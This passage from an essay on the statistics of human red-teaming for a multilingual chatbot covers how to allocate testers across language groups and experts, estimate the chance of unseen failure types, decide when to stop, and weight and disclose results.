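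Neyman's rule therefore needs standard deviations that the company doesn't yet have. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that in practice researchers have to learn them from the same samples they use for the estimate, so allocation becomes a series of decisions. In a small pilot with ten speakers of A and a true success rate of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none succeeds. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would recruit no more speakers of A, even though they make up half the chatbot's users. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group's results keeps the estimated standard deviation above zero.

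The gain from Neyman's rule is also small. If the testers were random samples of each group, the 95% margin of error would be 4.2 points with proportional allocation and 4.0 with Neyman's rule. The benefit was similarly modest in a benchmark experiment in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026). Compared with simple random sampling, the squared error was 91% as large with proportional allocation and 84% as large with an approximate version of Neyman's rule. For the imaginary chatbot, the figures are 91% and 83%.

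Neither rule suits a search. Suppose one speaker of D in 20 would find a particular failure, and nobody else would. Ten testers have a 40% chance of finding it and 17 have a 58% chance. The number needed for a 95% chance is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, so 59 testers

If there were ten such failures, independent of one another, 59 testers would find nine or ten on average. It would take 103 testers to have a 95% chance of finding all ten.

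Testing D more heavily costs surprisingly little precision:

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Margin of error, in points | Chance of finding the failure in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 4.2 | 40% |
| Neyman | 76 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 4.4 | 92% |
| Severity-weighted | 51 | 42 | 61 | 46 | 4.4 | 91% |

In this example, equal allocation raises the chance of finding the failure by 34 points compared with Neyman's rule and adds only 0.4 points to the margin of error. This is a good trade-off for a team that has to both estimate and search.

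The last row accounts for how much harm a failure does. Suppose a dangerous answer about medicines does twice as much harm in language C as in A or B, and four times as much in D, because D's speakers have no poison helpline in their own language. To estimate average harm instead of the average success rate, the company multiplies each group's figure in Neyman's rule by the severity of a failure in that group. These multipliers are value judgments, and the company should publish them, since doubling one can shift a dozen or more testers between groups.

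### Adding people with expertise

Clinicians and fraud investigators are such a small share of users that any of these rules would give them at most one or two places. The company therefore reserves 30 places for them as a separate stratum and leaves them out of the average for users.

If one expert in ten would find a certain failure, 30 experts from the right field have a 96% chance of finding it. If the company spreads the 30 over six fields, with five people in each, the chance falls to 41%. The company settles on two fields, medicine and fraud, with 15 people in each, which gives a 79% chance in either field. It includes some people with partial training, such as pharmacy assistants, because specialists alone would leave out a group that may gain a lot from a chatbot.

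That leaves 170 places. The company gives 59 to language D to get its 95% chance there, and divides the other 111 by the severity-weighted rule. The final roster is 37 speakers of A, 30 of B, 44 of C, 59 of D, and 30 experts. The margin of error rises to 5.2 points. The company accepts this because automated attacks and older test sets already cover A and B fairly well, but few exist for D.

The company could also hold back some places until the first results arrive. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, studied how to find as many dangerous faults in a power grid as possible with a limited number of simulations. Their method estimates how much remains to be found from each source, adds a bonus for sources that have been tried only a few times, and sends the next request to the source with the highest total. For a red team, the sources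 would be the language groups. Participants need notice, so instead of choosing them one at a time, the company might fill 180 places at first and decide on the last 20 halfway through.

### When to stop searching

Suppose the testers log 1,000 failures, which the company sorts into types. Some types turn up dozens of times, but 120 have turned up only once. A method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

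chance of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ failures logged = 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12%

To see why, imagine removing one of the 1,000 failures at random and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. For 120 of the 1,000 failures it doesn't, so each of those would have been the first of its type if it had come last. At this rate, the company can expect to log about eight more failures before it finds another new type.

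The estimate is fairly rough. A bound by Bubeck and colleagues holds for any distribution of failures, and with 1,000 failures it gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way at the 95% level, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 28%. The bound is cautious, but narrowing the margin to five points would take about 10,000 failures.

The method also assumes that failures arrive independently, but testers often repeat a trick that works. One person who logs the same failure 30 times can make it look common. Counting how many testers found each type of failure avoids this. If 150 types were each found by only one of the 200 testers, another similar tester would find about 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75, new types on average. Even after 1,600 hours of testing, one more person would probably still be worth recruiting.

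Checking the estimate every day and stopping when it looks low enough is also a problem, because one of the checks may look good by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that works like a series of bets and remains valid however often a developer checks it.

In the simplest version, a developer who wants the chance of a new type of failure to be below 5% per session starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that each session will find nothing new. Each session without a new type multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.05. If the chance is still 5% or more, the bets are at best fair, so the money has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can stop when it does, which would take 62 sessions in a row without a new type. Because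 a single discovery loses 95% of the money, the full method averages over bets of different sizes and starting times.

Li and colleagues tried it on records of real people using AI coding agents, which contained 538 types of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a session revealing a new type was below 10%. A red team of 200 may therefore have to stop when its money runs out and report the remaining chance of finding a new type.

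The answer depends on how finely the company sorts failures and whether it counts severe failures separately. With 20 broad categories, there would soon be almost no types seen only once. Li and colleagues suggest treating a failure as already seen if the fixes for earlier ones would also prevent it. If 40 of the 1,000 failures were severe and 16 of those were of a type seen once, the next severe failure would have a 40% chance of being new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a separate count can't rule out a very rare failure that does enormous harm.

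These estimates apply only to the same kind of roster working under the same instructions. Ecologists and software testers use the term "sample coverage" for one minus the chance of a new type (Böhme, *STADS*, 2018), which would be 88% here. This is unrelated to coverage in the survey sense. A roster with only speakers of A and B might reach a sample coverage of 99%, meaning that these testers had nearly run out of new things to find, and still miss every failure that occurs only in C or D.

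Li and colleagues' method can adjust for differences between testers and users only if the developer knows how large those differences are. The company knows that speakers of language D are 5% of users and 35% of the 170 ordinary testers, but it doesn't know how much testers and users differ in curiosity, malice or patience.

### Weighting and reporting the results

After the sessions, the company publishes a table like this:

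| | A | B | C | D | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists used | Accounts | Accounts | Accounts, community groups | Accounts, community groups | Professional bodies |
| People invited | 410 | 300 | 290 | 240 | 75 |
| People who took part | 37 | 30 | 44 | 59 | 30 |
| Testers who refused a topic | 5 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Hours of testing | 296 | 240 | 352 | 472 | 240 |
| Hours in the group's language | 296 | 240 | 310 | 380 | Mixed |
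| Successes in the first hour | 2 | 3 | 11 | 24 | 9 |

Leaving out the experts, 40 of 170 testers succeeded, or 23.5%. That would be a badly misleading figure to publish, because the company deliberately recruited so many speakers of C and D. Weighting each language by its share of users gives

0.50 × 2/37 + 0.30 × 3/30 + 0.15 × 11/44 + 0.05 × 24/59 = 11.5%

This is close to the true 11.25%, but partly by luck, because there were so few successes in A. The calculation also assumes that testers within C and D came from the two lists in the right proportions.

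The rows on hours and refusals show gaps that don't appear in a headcount. Speakers of D spent 92 of their 472 hours in another language. If the chance of finding a failure depends on time spent in D, the 59 testers were equivalent to about 48 working only in D, and their chance of finding the failure in the earlier example falls from 95% to 91%. If all 14 refusals in D concerned self-harm, only 45 people tested that topic.

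Survey researchers already have rules for most of this. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asks its members to describe any part of the target population that a random sample's frame leaves out. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) also include the number of human responses from each frame, the languages offered, the payment, the weighting, and whether AI generated any of the responses. Under these rules, a company that used simulated teenagers would have to list them separately.

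Reports on red teaming have no equally settled rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives a good example of how briefly a report can disclose a skewed sample: "skewed toward US-based researchers (13 of 15)". The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming. Its planned scope includes terminology and methods for planning and running an exercise.

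The company should publish its instructions too. In their 2026 study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and found time limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some instructions defined harm in detail, and others left the definition to the tester. Results from two exercises that differ this much can't show whether one chatbot is safer than another, even if both rosters were perfect.

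### Cost, secrecy and unknown chances of selection

At $50 an hour, the testers' pay would come to $80,000, not counting the cost of finding them and judging their results. This is hard to compare with current practice because none of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 had published its full costs.

Speakers of D will probably cost the most to recruit. When costs differ, the standard version of Neyman's rule divides each group's figure by the square root of the cost per person. If a speaker of D costs four times as much as anyone else, this halves D's share relative to the other groups. *Generalized multiplicity adjusted Horvitz Thompson estimation as a unified approach* (2011) notes that combining several lists, or frames, can reduce costs with little loss of precision and helps to reach rare or hidden groups.

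A red team can also reduce the amount of human judging. Li and colleagues combined a cheap AI judge with human checks on a random selection of sessions. On average, this cut the number of human judgments needed from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. That tradeoff is attractive when a program generates the sessions, but much less so when a person has to take part in each one.

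A small language community has few possible testers, so if every developer wants 59 of them, developers will repeatedly ask the same people to provoke models into producing abuse about their own group. Developers could reduce this burden by sharing results.

Companies often keep red-teaming results secret to avoid giving attackers ideas. That is a reason to withhold successful prompts, but the hours worked in each language don't help an attacker. The bottom row of the table is more sensitive because it shows that D is the easiest language to exploit. The company could give that row to an outside assessor and publish it after fixing the problem. It should also merge very small groups, since colleagues might recognise the only pharmacist who speaks D.

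A statistician would probably object most to the margin of error. The company knows each account holder's chance of being invited but not their chance of accepting, and for community groups and professional bodies it knows neither. AAPOR allows researchers to give a margin for such samples only if they explain the model behind it. Otherwise they have to say that the sample wasn't random and how this may affect the conclusions. Meng's formula shows how badly even a slight link between volunteering and success can distort a rate.

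The company can investigate that link by offering twice the pay to a random half of the people it invites. If the higher offer brings in more people and they succeed less often, the original volunteers were probably more skilled than users in general. It can also compare those who accepted with those who declined on things it knows about both, such as how often they use the chatbot.

The company can then work out how wrong the estimate might be. Only 9% of the people invited in language A took part. If those who declined would have succeeded three percentage points more often than those who took part, the overall rate would rise by about 1.4 points. The same difference in language D would add only 0.1 points. So to improve the estimate, the company should put most of its effort into recruiting reluctant speakers of A, even though it needs more speakers of D for the search.

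The company can't make the same correction for attackers, because nobody has a list of them and the methods for sampling hidden populations mostly don't work for people who misuse chatbots. It can still hire people to imitate attackers and fix the problems they find, but it can't use their success rate to estimate that of real attackers.
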